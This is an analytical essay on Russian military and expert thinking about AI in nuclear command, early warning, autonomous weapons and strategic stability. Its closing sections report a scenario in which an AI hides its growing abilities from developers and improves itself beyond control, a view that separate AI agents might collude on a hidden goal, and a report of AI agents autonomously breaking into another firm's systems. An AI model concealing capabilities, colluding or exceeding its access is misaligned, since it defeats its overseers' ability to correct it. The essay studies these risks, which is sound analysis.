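The verdict is also hard to reconcile with Stefanovich's rule that the perceived threat is crucial. Under that rule, Russians cannot settle by themselves whether Russian missiles stabilize, because the answer depends on how the missiles look from Washington, Warsaw or Berlin. In his own account of the arms race, Washington used the new Russian weapons to justify work on its arsenal.

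He comes closer to following his rule in the PIR Center chapter. There he discusses the Russian campaign against Ukraine's arms industry and energy supply alongside the Ukrainian strikes on bombers and radars, and he accepts that steps meant to deter may look destabilizing to the country they are aimed at. He also rejects the idea that a limited use of nuclear weapons could restore deterrence, calling it "a terminal stage of the flawed logic". Karaganov has argued publicly for that idea since 2023.

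## The military view that AI improves warning and command

Russian officers and military engineers write about AI with more confidence than the specialists at IMEMO. In their journals, they describe it mainly as a tool for making faster, better-informed decisions, and many regard falling behind the United States as a danger in itself.

The best guide to this literature is Oleg Shakirov's annotated bibliography, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023). Its material on warning, command and support work comes mostly from military journals, and its material on strategic stability and arms control mostly from international relations journals. Shakirov found that the two groups of authors overlap only occasionally. Officers who propose uses of AI, such as a neural network for a missile division, therefore seldom have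 to answer objections from arms control specialists.

### From cybernetics to the 2022 concept

Soviet military interest in AI dates from the early 1960s, when cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, was in fashion. According to Shakirov, a new institute in Zelenograd led by the physicist Vitaly Stafeyev began work on neural networks for missile defence in 1962. A neural network is a set of simple connected units that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 1969 the Defence Ministry published *Cybernetics and Warfare* by Viktor Bokarev, a colonel and engineer. Bokarev explored how a machine might model the human mind and concluded that artificial reasoning would one day be feasible, despite great obstacles.

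Other work was less ambitious. *The Use of Mathematical Network Planning Methods in Military Affairs* (McMahon, 1978) contains a secret Soviet article from a 1967 issue of *Military Thought*, now the General Staff's main journal. McMahon sent the article to the director of the CIA. It uses network diagrams to model planning and troop control, including one for the steps in launching a single missile.

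Saltini (2023) recounts in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that both superpowers went on to automate parts of launch planning, missile targeting and early warning, partly to give officials more time to think before retaliating. False alarms soon persuaded both governments to keep people checking the data and making the final decision. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a study of Russian military journals from 2014 to 2024, describes the most developed of the older Russian control systems as programs that apply fixed rules and do not learn.

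By 2009 the encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, had an entry on military AI. Stefanovich reports that it named three areas of interest: decision support, missile guidance, and "expert systems" that apply specialists' stored knowledge to a problem.

Political attention followed in 2017, when Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2018 the Defence Ministry held its first AI conference and opened ERA, a technology park with AI among its eight research priorities. It made its 46th Central Research Institute the lead organisation for military AI in 2021 and created an AI department in 2022. Also in 2022, Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, approved a concept for how the armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI.

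The ministry has never published the concept. Puranen and Kukkola also mention it, but they cite Shakirov, so they don't independently confirm his account. Outsiders know the document's title and roughly what it is about, but not whether it covers nuclear forces or what it forbids.

### What Burenok and Kokoshin expect

Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general, is one of the most prominent Russian authors on military AI. He headed the 46th institute and later became president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews his April 2021 article in *Military Thought*.

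Burenok complains that Russian journalists and military writers call any system with a simple algorithm "AI". He reserves the term for computers that can make decisions under significant uncertainty, from mixed and incomplete information, in a changing situation. They must also be able to improve their own software when they encounter something their designers did not foresee. By this standard, much of what Russian authors call AI is ordinary automation.

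He expects AI to change the whole struggle for power between states, including its economic and information sides. He lists military uses ranging from predicting accidents at bases to forecasting an enemy's moves, and thinks AI will help commanders rank targets, plan the next step and adjust the plan in real time. But he considers command much harder to automate than weapons, because situations in war do not repeat and nobody can write algorithms for all of them. So far, he writes, automation only prepares the initial information that a commander uses to decide.

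Andrei Kokoshin, a former deputy defence minister, goes further, arguing that AI should give leaders a good view of the political, military and tactical situation, and so reduce what Clausewitz called the fog of war, even while an enemy is waging cyber warfare. Doing so during cyber warfare is the difficult part, because of the corrupted data that Karasev warns about. Kokoshin is evidently aware of this. Puranen and Kukkola cite him to support their finding that Russian authors see AI as both a tool of deterrence and a threat to it.

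According to Puranen and Kukkola, some Russian authors, including Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the head of the General Staff Academy, suggest that AI might make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. Such a figure means little unless its author specifies the weapon, the target and how effectiveness was measured. Burenok's case, as Fink presents it, rests on definitions and foreign programmes, chiefly American ones, rather than on trials of Russian systems.

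### Maintenance and guard duty

Most of the proposals for nuclear forces are a long way from the launch order. Two authors in Shakirov's bibliography, Matvienko and Uvarov, listed eight classes of tasks for AI in the Strategic Missile Forces in 2021. Seven of them are support work:

- routing communications traffic
- protecting networks
- designing security systems
- guarding bases and patrol routes
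- checking identities
- processing sensor signals to judge whether weapons are reliable
- recognising patterns

The eighth is decision support.

Maintenance software estimates from sensor readings how much longer a component will work, so that crews can replace it before it fails. This is attractive to a force that has repeatedly extended the service life of old missiles. A 2018 neural network calculates how much weight to give each sign of wear. Its developers tested it on air conditioners and hoped to adapt it to various missile systems. Stefanovich expects such tools to save money and keep missiles ready. However, success with air conditioners is weak evidence that the network would work on missiles, because an air conditioner runs for much of the day and breaks down fairly often, while a missile stands idle for years and gives engineers few failures to learn from. Zaitsev, Kanushkin and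 colleagues, most of them from the Missile Forces' own academy, have also worked on diagnosing equipment with neural networks (*Approach to testing and diagnosis system using aerospace neural network identifier*).

According to Shakirov, the 2015 plan's developers used a mathematical model to estimate the effects of automating supplies for mobile missile units. They expected the software to shorten the whole management cycle by a factor of 1.9 and information processing by 2.8, with the smallest gain in decision-making, by a factor of 1.3. They also expected it to double the likelihood that an order gets through during a nuclear attack or under jamming.

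Work on physical protection is further along. Guards use sensors and software to watch for saboteurs around silos and mobile launchers, and can respond with remotely controlled guns. Colonel General Sergei Karakayev, who commands the Missile Forces, has described Typhoon-M, a vehicle that uses radar and optical sensors to look for sabotage groups. The missile division at Kozelsk has remote-controlled firing posts. At launch sites for the Yars missile and the Avangard glide vehicle, a system called Dym-2 combines thermal cameras with weapons and can operate under human control or autonomously. Designers plan to equip the new Sarmat missile's sites with gun turrets that use neural networks to recognise people and objects.

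The evidence here is mostly officials' descriptions, which establish that the equipment exists but not how often it mistakes a friend for an enemy. Researchers still treat such errors as an open problem. The clearest case of possible autonomous fire in this literature is a gun that guards nuclear missiles. If it fired by mistake at a launch site during a crisis, the incident could look like sabotage.

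### Sorting early-warning signals

Early-warning software has to distinguish missile launches in radar and satellite data from sunlight, satellites, debris and equipment faults, and then estimate where the missile is going. Andrei Zhuravlev, a lieutenant colonel, argues that people can no longer process the volume of modern radar imagery, and that neural networks could do so quickly and reliably. According to Saltini, other Russian specialists want radars to handle tasks that older algorithms perform badly, such as recognising types of target.

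Much of this work is already automated. The Don-2N radar, part of Moscow's missile defences, can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets by itself, though operators must still press the button to launch an interceptor. In March 2022 the warning system automatically detected a North Korean launch. Shakirov reports that, according to Sergei Suchkov, who headed the main warning centre, the crew still analysed the missile's flight and made the final decision on whether the launch was real.

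Both examples support the claim that machines can detect and track. They don't show how well a machine could tell an attack from everything else, which is harder because attacks are so rare. Suppose that one suspicious signal in 10,000 is a real attack, and that software catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. The numbers are invented, and generous to the software. Out of a million signals:

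- 100 are real attacks, of which the software flags 99 and misses one.
- 999,900 are something else, of which the software flags 9,999.
- The crew therefore gets 10,098 alarms, and 99 of them are real.

That is just under 1 percent. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f),

where *p* is the share of signals that are real attacks, *c* the share of attacks that the software catches, and *f* the share of other signals that it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, almost everything depends on *f*.

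| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The software catches every attack | 1% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of other signals instead of 1% | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% | 50% |
| A second, independent system with the same error rates must agree | 49% |
| A crisis makes 1 signal in 100 a real attack | 50% |

The calculation supports Zhuravlev's argument in one respect. Software would reduce the signals facing the crew from a million to about ten thousand, leaving far more time for each. This is an excellent way to sort signals, but the resulting alarms would be terrible grounds for launching missiles, because 99 out of 100 would be false.

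A second system helps a great deal, and a third would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 99 percent, but only if the systems make their mistakes independently. Satellites and radars detect different things, so crews compare their readings. If the same AI model interpreted both sets of readings, or if developers trained two models on the same simulated attacks, one flaw could cause errors in both systems at once. Participants in the crisis exercises that Saltini describes asked for separate warning systems for this reason.

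Nobody can measure the 99 percent catch rate on real attacks either, since there have been none. Developers can use data from test launches, but for an actual nuclear attack they must invent the data.

The best-known Soviet false alarm shows how an officer's judgment can correct a computer's warning. On 26 September 1983 a computer reported that a satellite had detected one American missile and then several more. The crew found no fault in the equipment but could not see any launch in the satellite's picture. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only a few missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. In the terms of the formula, he thought *p* was low and *f* was high. Investigators later concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult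 lighting.

Podvig thinks other officers would have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov, and that people exaggerate the danger of that night. He also describes lesser-known cases. In 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program without telling his superiors while he was showing the system to a visiting party official. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

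Podvig says the system's bad reputation helped keep the country safe, because crews who expected malfunctions did not rush to believe an alarm. This complicates the case for AI. Better software would produce fewer false alarms, but officers would probably trust each one more, and they would have less practice in rejecting them. The improvement could still be worth having, but only if it reduced errors by more than it reduced healthy suspicion.

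### Advice for commanders

The papers in Shakirov's bibliography call for software that sorts reports and proposes options. They argue that war is speeding up and that commanders have to work with large amounts of varied and contradictory data. Some writers at the Missile Forces and the army's Combined Arms Academy expect the contest between the two sides' intelligence, command and strike systems to be decisive.

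Saltini's survey cites Russian experts who say AI already supports daily routine and combat management in nuclear forces. Her table also lists "semi-automatic" transmission of launch orders as a possible future use. *Military Thought* and similar journals contain many claims that AI will make command faster and more precise, but few of the works that Saltini, Shakirov or Puranen and Kukkola cite appear to include test results.

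Recent work is more specific and mostly about conventional war. In *Analysis of Reconnaissance Information About Enemy Objects Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Kuklin (2025) of the Mikhailovskaya Artillery Academy presents methods for identifying important, highly mobile enemy targets from reconnaissance reports. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the war in Ukraine has also moved Russian effort away from one comprehensive automated command system and towards software for particular tactical tasks.

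A method for finding howitzers does not transfer easily to nuclear command. An artillery officer can fire, see the result and correct the software the next day, and thousands of such corrections can make it good. Nuclear commanders would get no such practice, so Burenok's own point about situations that never repeat applies most strongly to them.

Saltini's exercises give a little evidence about how people might use such advice. The participants were analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies, drawn from all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Many preferred traditional systems to AI in the simulated crises, for both analysis and early warning. Participants tended to trust the software when its output matched what they already believed, and younger participants trusted it more readily. If real commanders behaved this way, AI would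 reinforce their first impressions more often than it corrected them. Two exercises with invited experts cannot establish whether they would, but the Russian claim that AI will improve decisions depends on how commanders use its advice.

Russian officers respond to the worry about false alarms by saying that people will stay in charge. Igor Fazletdinov, one of the military scholars whom Shakirov cites, holds that no level of AI should remove people from the control of nuclear weapons. Karakayev says that the system for delivering combat orders is automated but not automatic, meaning that it needs a person to act, and he rejects the idea that AI will replace duty crews. These assurances only partly answer the worry, because they do not address the danger that Stefanovich sees in officers relying entirely on the software.

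### Perimeter

Enthusiasts and critics of automation both often cite Perimeter, the Soviet-era system for passing on a launch order if an attack has destroyed the leadership. The launch procedure that Podvig describes needs people at two points, although many people know the system as the Dead Hand and believe it can start a nuclear war by itself. The leaders must first send the preliminary command. Later, after the reserve command post has confirmed the explosions and the loss of the leadership, someone there must by all indications still assess the situation and decide whether to issue the order.

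Soviet leaders never adopted the automatic version, which would have removed that second decision. Officials considered switching it on only in a period of threat and telling the adversary it was on, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership.

The designers of Soviet nuclear command aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No one could have tested whether they met that target.

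Perimeter's defenders can point out that it gives leaders a reason to wait rather than launch on a radar signal alone, because a reserve post can retaliate after they are dead. The American analyst Samuel Bendett, quoted by Fox News, thinks Perimeter's survival implies that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automatic ones. On this reading, Russia has had decades to make it fully automatic and has chosen not to.

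Critics think software could take over the decision left to the reserve post. Stefanovich considers full automation technically feasible, and he wrote that the idea could return if strategic stability deteriorated quickly. Relations have become much worse since then, which makes his warning more relevant but does not show that anyone has acted on the idea.

By Burenok's strict definition, Perimeter is not AI, because its conditions are fixed and it does not learn. It is a poor guide to how a modern neural network would behave. The route of the order is more instructive, because it bypasses every command post between the reserve centre and the silos. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Missile Forces. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. The designers of Perimeter had a good reason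 to bypass officers like these, who might be dead by the time the order was sent, but doing so would leave few people to catch an error at the reserve post.

### Doubts inside the military

Some of the strongest reservations come from people who build or study these systems. Yuri Anoshko, director general of Radio Technical and Information Systems, accepts AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults in radar stations. But he insists on leaving decisions based on early-warning data to people, because a software error could have irreversible consequences, and he cites the film *The Terminator* as an illustration.

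Burenok's 2021 article for *Military Thought* lists five problems that developers everywhere still had to solve:

- turning political and military knowledge into a form that a computer can use
- modelling how people reason in combat
- letting people and machines talk in ordinary language, including when someone gives an informal order in mortal danger
- planning operations from constantly changing data
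- training systems while they are in use

Large language models have since made great progress on conversation. The other four remain difficult, especially for nuclear war, where there is little experience to learn from. Burenok ends by warning that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path".

In a second article, *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, Burenok (2021) sets out eight problems, several of them about the law of war. For instance, it is unclear whom a court should punish if software decides on a criminal attack, and he doubts that it should be a commander who could not control the system. Three other problems directly concern warning and command. Hackers could distort what a system does. Jamming, electromagnetic pulses or explosions could disrupt a very advanced AI so badly that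 it behaved like a person losing his mind. Officers might also stop improving their own knowledge and skills if software did most of the work.

The last of these is the most serious for early warning, because crews need skill to overrule a machine. Burenok calls for an international agreement and national rules on how developers design, test and introduce military AI. He dismisses the Pentagon's ethical principles as good intentions without any mechanism behind them. As far as outsiders can tell, Russian assurances about human control also lack such a mechanism.

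Protasov and colleagues, researchers at the Defence Ministry, see two possible futures. In one, AI makes deterrence so universal that strategic stability becomes absolute. In the other, a country wrongly comes to believe it has superiority, and unintended escalation becomes more likely. The second is more plausible, because a government can overrate secret software that nobody has tried in a nuclear war. "Absolute" stability would require every nuclear power to judge the others' capabilities correctly.

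Some writers are plainly sceptical. Alexander Nemchenko's *Искусственный интеллект или машинное обучение* (2023) ("Artificial intelligence or machine learning"), a set of slides for a centre run by MGIMO and the air-defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey, calls AI a media counterpart of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan, which Nemchenko considers a geopolitical bluff. Progress in AI since 2023 has made that comparison less convincing, although exaggerated claims for particular weapons are still common.

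The usual reply to these doubts is that Russia must compete. Many Russian authors describe military AI as an arms race between the United States and China, and argue that Russia needs "mirror measures" to prevent American dominance. Puranen and Kukkola found that authors who acknowledge the risks of such a race still regard military AI as essential. Competition explains why Russia wants the technology, but it does not answer Anoshko's objection, which concerns errors in Russian software and would apply whatever the United States did.

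Newer articles deal more with practical questions. *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security* (Zatsarinny and Ivanov, 2025) discusses the main obstacles to adopting AI and the training of specialists. *Methodology for assessing risks of artificial intelligence technologies application* (Nikolaev and Abramov) proposes a way to assess the risks of using AI in the analytical work of military command bodies. Such a method is closer to what nuclear command would need than another list of AI's benefits.

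### Shakirov's recommendations

Three of Shakirov's eight recommendations to the five nuclear powers are meant to help them understand one another. He proposes that they add AI terms to their shared glossary of nuclear terms, hold regular meetings that include AI practitioners, and try "fear-mapping", in which they list the worst outcomes they can imagine and work out how to prevent each. He points out that the lack of a common vocabulary also hampers discussion within countries, which fits Burenok's complaint about the word "AI".

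Soviet-American treaties forbade interference with the satellites and other means that each side used to check the other's compliance. Shakirov suggests discussing whether a similar rule could protect AI in nuclear forces, for example by putting certain targets off-limits to hackers. He also wants governments to study the threat that AI-enabled drones pose to nuclear forces and command posts.

The remaining three concern the software itself. Governments should look for uses of AI that make relations more stable, borrow risk assessment and auditing methods from fields with more experience, and examine how AI in support functions could affect critical functions.

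Maintenance and supply systems could also affect launch decisions. A program that wrongly reports many missiles as unfit could lead leaders to believe they have less to retaliate with than they do. If the 2015 supply system worked as its developers hoped, it would also carry orders during a nuclear attack, which would make it part of nuclear command.

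## The view that military AI is itself a danger

Some Russian authors, most of them connected with the PIR Center or the Diplomatic Academy, worry that the military AI race endangers every country in it, whereas officers and engineers who write for the military journals worry mainly that Russia will fall behind. Vadim Kozyulin, a chief research fellow at the academy, makes the broadest case that the race is dangerous in a 2026 lecture, *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military artificial intelligence").

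### Railways and the Schlieffen Plan

Kozyulin starts from what he calls "technological predetermination", the idea that new technology shapes the plans for the next war. His first example is Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1905, which promised a short war through a crushing blow to the enemy's flank. The plan depended on railways, the telegraph, conscription and mobilization schedules, and he presents these four as the mechanism that drew Europe into the First World War. In the usual history of 1914, armies moved by timetable, so a government that paused for talks while its neighbour mobilized risked losing the first battles.

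He adds that tanks led to the Blitzkrieg, long-range aircraft to carpet bombing, lasers and supercomputers to Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan, and data networks to the American concept of "multi-domain operations".

This is weak as a general law. Kozyulin himself names both a British and a German theorist of tank warfare, John Fuller and Heinz Guderian, but only Germany built its 1940 campaign around the idea. The United States also moved from massive retaliation to flexible response within about a decade, though it had nuclear weapons throughout. Kozyulin fits this change into his scheme by attributing it to ground troops, tactical aircraft and conventional submarines, but none of these were new. The railway example still supports the narrower claim that, with some technologies, whoever waits is at a disadvantage.

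### Three threats and a survey of rules

Kozyulin sorts the dangers of military AI into three groups:

- People lose meaningful control over weapons that choose their own targets.
- Armed forces "outsource" intelligence, communications and command to software, which leaves leaders in "strategic time pressure".
- AI undermines strategic stability.

He begins with the narrow definition of strategic stability from the 1990 Soviet-American statement and adds "arms race stability", meaning that neither side has a reason to expand its arsenal sharply. Most of his evidence is about US military spending. Between 2010 and 2024 the US military budget grew by 26 percent, while spending on military research and development grew by 129 percent, from $63.3 billion to $145 billion. These figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation. Prices rose by more than 40 percent over the period, so in real terms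 the total budget shrank, while research and development spending still grew by more than half.

That is a real shift towards future weapons, although the total covers aircraft and submarines as well as AI. His international comparison is much less useful. It relies on figures that governments reported to the UN, which put military research spending at 687 million roubles (about €10 million) for Russia in 2016 and some €60 billion for the United States in 2015. Russia was developing a nuclear-powered torpedo and several hypersonic missiles at the time, so €10 million cannot be the real total.

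His survey of attempts at regulation covers the eleven guiding principles that came out of the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, an American political declaration of 2023, and three international summits on responsible military AI. He also lists unofficial efforts, such as a draft code of conduct from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and a Chinese-American dialogue run by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. Of all these, only the Pentagon's directive binds anyone, and it binds only the American military. (His slide on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI appears to confuse it with a separate one on autonomous weapons.)

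### How Kozyulin's position has changed

Kozyulin named the same three threats in an essay for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) volume edited by Saalman (2019). His view of the threats has changed little since then, but he now proposes different remedies.

| Question | 2019 essay | 2026 lecture |
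|---|---|---|
| Can states ban autonomous weapons? | A ban would need complex solutions that "seem distant possibilities" | No |
| Would such weapons obey the laws of war? | Many analysts, lawyers and human rights groups expect violations | They could obey them better than people do |
| What should states do next? | Perhaps a political declaration first, as groundwork for verification and binding obligations | Continue the UN talks in their present forum and let each state choose its own form of control |
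| Should armies be more open? | Yes: add armed drones to European agreements on conventional forces, with visits to airbases and advance notice of exercises | Absent from his conclusions |

He gives four obstacles to a ban: states do not trust one another, nobody can verify compliance, radio links are limited, and enemies jam them. The last two give militaries a reason to build more autonomy into drones, because a drone that loses contact with its operator is useless unless it can carry on alone.

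Kozyulin bases his claim about the laws of war on the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. Human rights organizations confirmed strikes on civilian targets there with artillery, rockets, cluster munitions, aerial bombs and ballistic missiles, all ordinary weapons under human control. The strikes are evidence that people behave badly in war, which few lawyers would dispute, but not that software would behave better. To comply with the laws of war, a machine would have to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. In his table of requirements, Kozyulin treats this as a matter of knowledge and "computing capacity", which assumes that the hardest part is already solved.

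In 2024 he had sounded more pessimistic. Writing with Evgeny Pashentsev, a colleague at the Diplomatic Academy, he warned that distance makes war feel like a computer game to drone operators, and that the AI race pushes humanitarian law into the background. They expected countries that fell behind to turn to the most inhumane weapons: nuclear, anti-satellite, cyber and possibly biological ones. This prediction deserves more attention because it shows how an AI race could increase reliance on nuclear weapons even if no system malfunctions.

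The 2026 conclusions closely follow Russian diplomats' position at the UN. Kozyulin works for the Foreign Ministry's academy, and the cooperative measures he favoured in 2019 lost their basis when Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether he changed his mind or narrowed his advice to what his government would accept.

### Decisions too fast for diplomacy

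Kozyulin's own contribution is the argument about time. Put together from the essay and the lecture, it runs as follows:

1. Satellites, drones and radars produce more data than officers can read. Before the Pentagon's Project Maven began sorting drone footage with AI, analysts spent 80 percent of their working time just looking at images.
2. One side hands the sorting to software, and its forces react faster. Pentagon officials have said that AI and satellites can cut the time needed to destroy a target from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.
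3. The other side cannot afford to be slower, so it automates too.
4. Software begins to propose whole courses of action. In the 2019 essay, Kozyulin imagined people who only choose a scenario and "push the start button".
5. A crisis breaks out. Diplomats need hours or days to find out what the other government intends, and the military advantage goes to whoever acts within minutes.

In the introduction to the SIPRI volume, Saalman argues that the pressure to automate is psychological as well as technical, because governments that merely suspect they are behind their rivals will delegate more to machines.

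Kozyulin compares this to the stock exchange, where people set priorities and trading programs then make thousands of deals a day, each taking about three milliseconds to confirm. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move strangely and cancel mistaken deals afterwards. Armies have no similar safeguards, which makes the comparison more alarming. The comparison also suggests a remedy that Kozyulin does not discuss, an agreement between nuclear powers to pause when automated forces clash.

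The argument is most convincing below the nuclear threshold. Faster software could take away the days in which leaders might still stop a conventional war from escalating. It would not shorten the time for the final decision to launch if Russia's General Staff still waits for nuclear explosions first, as Podvig believes.

The lecture also updates the argument to include "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks without constant supervision. Kozyulin points to a Pentagon programme that is experimenting with such agents for managing battles, and warns that AI still invents facts and explains its conclusions poorly. Russia's National Defence Management Centre, which links 73 federal bodies and some 1,320 state corporations and defence firms, belongs at step 3 by his own logic, yet he mainly describes how far it outperforms its American counterpart.

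### Errors by autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Kozyulin's main worry, which Burenok shares, is who would be accountable for an unlawful killing by such a weapon. The computer scientist D. R. Scheftelowitsch explains the technical worry better in an essay in a 2018 working paper from the Russian International Affairs Council.

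A recognition program has trouble with anything that fits none of the categories in its training examples. Small changes to its input can also mislead it. Researchers have fooled face recognition with harmless-looking spectacles, and made a program label a panda as a monkey by changing the photograph in ways no person could see.

Neither author traces the error to a nuclear crisis, but the steps are easy to imagine. A Russian or American underwater drone misidentifies a vessel and sinks it. The victim's government cannot tell whether a software fault or an order caused the attack, and the drone's owner may not know either until engineers have examined its records. An apology that blames the machine sounds like an excuse. How far the crisis escalates then depends much more on whether the two governments are talking than on the drone.

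Autonomous weapons are harder to regulate because they are difficult to define. Kozyulin points out that a loose definition could include the S-400 air defence system, cruise missiles, homing torpedoes and even the Topol-M intercontinental missile, because they all steer themselves after launch. Russia would not accept rules that unintentionally covered its nuclear missiles.

### Fakes in a crisis

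Pashentsev has written more than anyone else at the academy about AI-generated disinformation. In one of his examples, a fabricated video shows Israel's prime minister talking about seizing the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. The video spreads across the Middle East faster than anyone can check it. Crowds and allied governments demand a response, and leaders have to deal with the anger even if they know or suspect that the video is false.

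His real case shows the opposite danger, that a true reassurance can fail when it is most needed because people know convincing fakes exist. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, disappeared from public view for months after a reported stroke. When he appeared in a stiff and strange-looking New Year address, his rivals declared the video a deepfake, although it was genuine. A week later, army officers cited the video in a failed coup attempt.

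For nuclear powers, the second danger may be more serious. Leaders are unlikely to launch missiles because of something on social media, since they can consult intelligence services and early-warning systems. But they also use public statements to calm crises, and an adversary's population or generals might not believe a genuine one. Direct lines between governments can help if both sides still answer them.

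### Easier production of weapons of mass destruction

Stefanovich was unusually direct about this danger in September 2026, when he told Sputnik's Chinese service that AI can make nuclear and all other weapons of mass destruction much easier to produce. He cited reports from the American AI company Anthropic, which often describe non-state groups, and sometimes states, using AI to develop or improve weapons, missiles and drones.

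He added that AI cannot replace traditional research, engineering and testing, though it can make the process more efficient. This limit matters more for nuclear weapons than for chemical or biological ones, because a group that wants a nuclear bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which software cannot provide. Chemical and biological weapons need more common materials, so lack of expertise is a larger obstacle, and AI can supply expertise.

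A student raised the same issue at a seminar that the PIR Center and MGIMO held in Moscow in December 2025, saying that models open to ordinary users could already produce instructions for toxic agents by mistake. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a member of the PIR Center's advisory board, replied that international forums were working on limits for specialized biological models. She blamed the slow progress on large technology companies that resist strict rules (PIR Center, 2025).

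Politicians make this argument more crudely. In August 2026, Duma deputy Andrei Svintsov said that AI with access to data on weapons of mass destruction would threaten all humanity, according to Life.ru. But he did identify something governments can control, which is the data they give a model access to.

### General AI that hides what it can do

Tseshkovskaya's main subject at the seminar was loss of control. She distinguished narrow AI, which solves specialized tasks, from general AI, which matches human abilities, and superintelligence, which could surpass humanity as a whole. Her scenario has four steps:

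1. Developers build a system whose reasoning they cannot inspect. While pursuing the goals that people gave it, the system forms intermediate goals of its own, and some of these conflict with human values.
2. The system realizes that it has become more intelligent than people, and "may choose to conceal this fact".
3. It improves itself. Each version is better at making the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the pace exceeds what people can follow.
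4. By the time anyone notices, it may be too late to intervene.

The argument depends mostly on the concealment in step 2. Without it, developers could measure a system's abilities and stop before step 3. A system would have a reason to hide its abilities if it expected people to restrict it and if restriction would interfere with its goals. Whether real systems would develop such reasons is an empirical question, and Tseshkovskaya treated the underlying problem of aligning AI with human values as unsolved.

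Another student asked whether many separate AI agents could restrain one another. She cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who thinks this would not work because the other agents might notice a dangerous hidden goal before people did and cooperate in pursuing it.

She was calmer about the armed forces. She thought AI was unlikely to replace officers completely in the coming decades, and said that Russia was still working on basic technological problems and computing capacity. She also said, correctly, that states which build AI thoroughly into government and defence will gain significant strategic advantages. The prospect of those advantages makes her scenario hard to prevent.

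Loss of control remains a minority concern in Russian security writing. It is not among Kozyulin's three threats, and Savelyev and Alexandria's experts did not rank AI of any kind among the leading factors in strategic stability. In 2018 the introduction to the Russian International Affairs Council's paper called apocalyptic alarm about AI groundless, though it treated an arms race as a serious danger. By 2024 Kozyulin and Pashentsev did not rule out AI becoming an independent actor in the medium term, and they wanted early preparation because, in their view, the fate of humanity was at stake.

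Published work may understate the concern. When a student asked whether Russia had a debate like the West's between optimists and pessimists, Tseshkovskaya said it did, but that it was "more closed in nature" and took place among experts and companies that seldom speak in public. Pashentsev's work suggests another reason for reticence. He considers frightening people about AI a form of psychological attack, because fear could slow a country's development and leave it behind, so an author who agrees has to be careful about warning Russians of AI's dangers.

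### Russian replies to the American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety measures could keep up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Russian state media reported this without hostility. Mironov (2026), in *Создатель нейросети Claude призвал замедлить развитие ИИ ради безопасности* ("The creator of the Claude neural network has called for slower AI development for the sake of safety"), quoted Amodei at length. He also mentioned that Amodei was alarmed partly by reports that OpenAI's agents had autonomously broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

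Later comment was less enthusiastic and came mostly from business people and journalists. Natalya Kaspersky, head of the security company InfoWatch, told the radio station Business FM that the main danger was the military use of AI, not a machine uprising. Experts interviewed by the business daily *Vedomosti* suspected that the companies expected a financial bubble to burst and were presenting this to investors as a security problem. A second Business FM report noted that the American executives had started the race themselves and that Beijing saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese developers.

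The security institutes said much less about Amodei's appeal. Sputnik mentioned it in its report on Stefanovich, but quoted him only on weapons production. The institutes' limited response is a little surprising, since an American slowdown would give Russia time to catch up, unless the same limits applied to Russian developers.

Officials voiced more concern about AI in the autumn. In November Vladimir Putin warned that AI could do harm, including in the military sphere, and the military commentator Yuri Knutov told the weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* that AI was a worse threat than nuclear weapons. This comparison is hard to defend as long as AI can destroy a city in half an hour only through the weapons people connect to it.

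### The sceptics

Vasily Kashin, who directs a centre for European and international studies at the Higher School of Economics, thinks that people exaggerate how much AI will change war. In an October 2026 column, summarized by *Kommersant*, he calls the expected "AI revolution" a dangerous illusion. He sees AI and drones as one stage in a longer transformation, and says they are already prompting countermeasures, including microwave weapons, lasers and automated anti-aircraft guns. If he is right, no country will keep a decisive advantage for long, and there is much less reason to fear that one will suddenly dominate. Kozyulin could answer that a rapid succession of weapons and countermeasures is itself an arms race. However, *Kommersant* headlined its summary of Kashin's column with the claim that AI could contribute to the wide use of nuclear weapons, which the summary does not explain.

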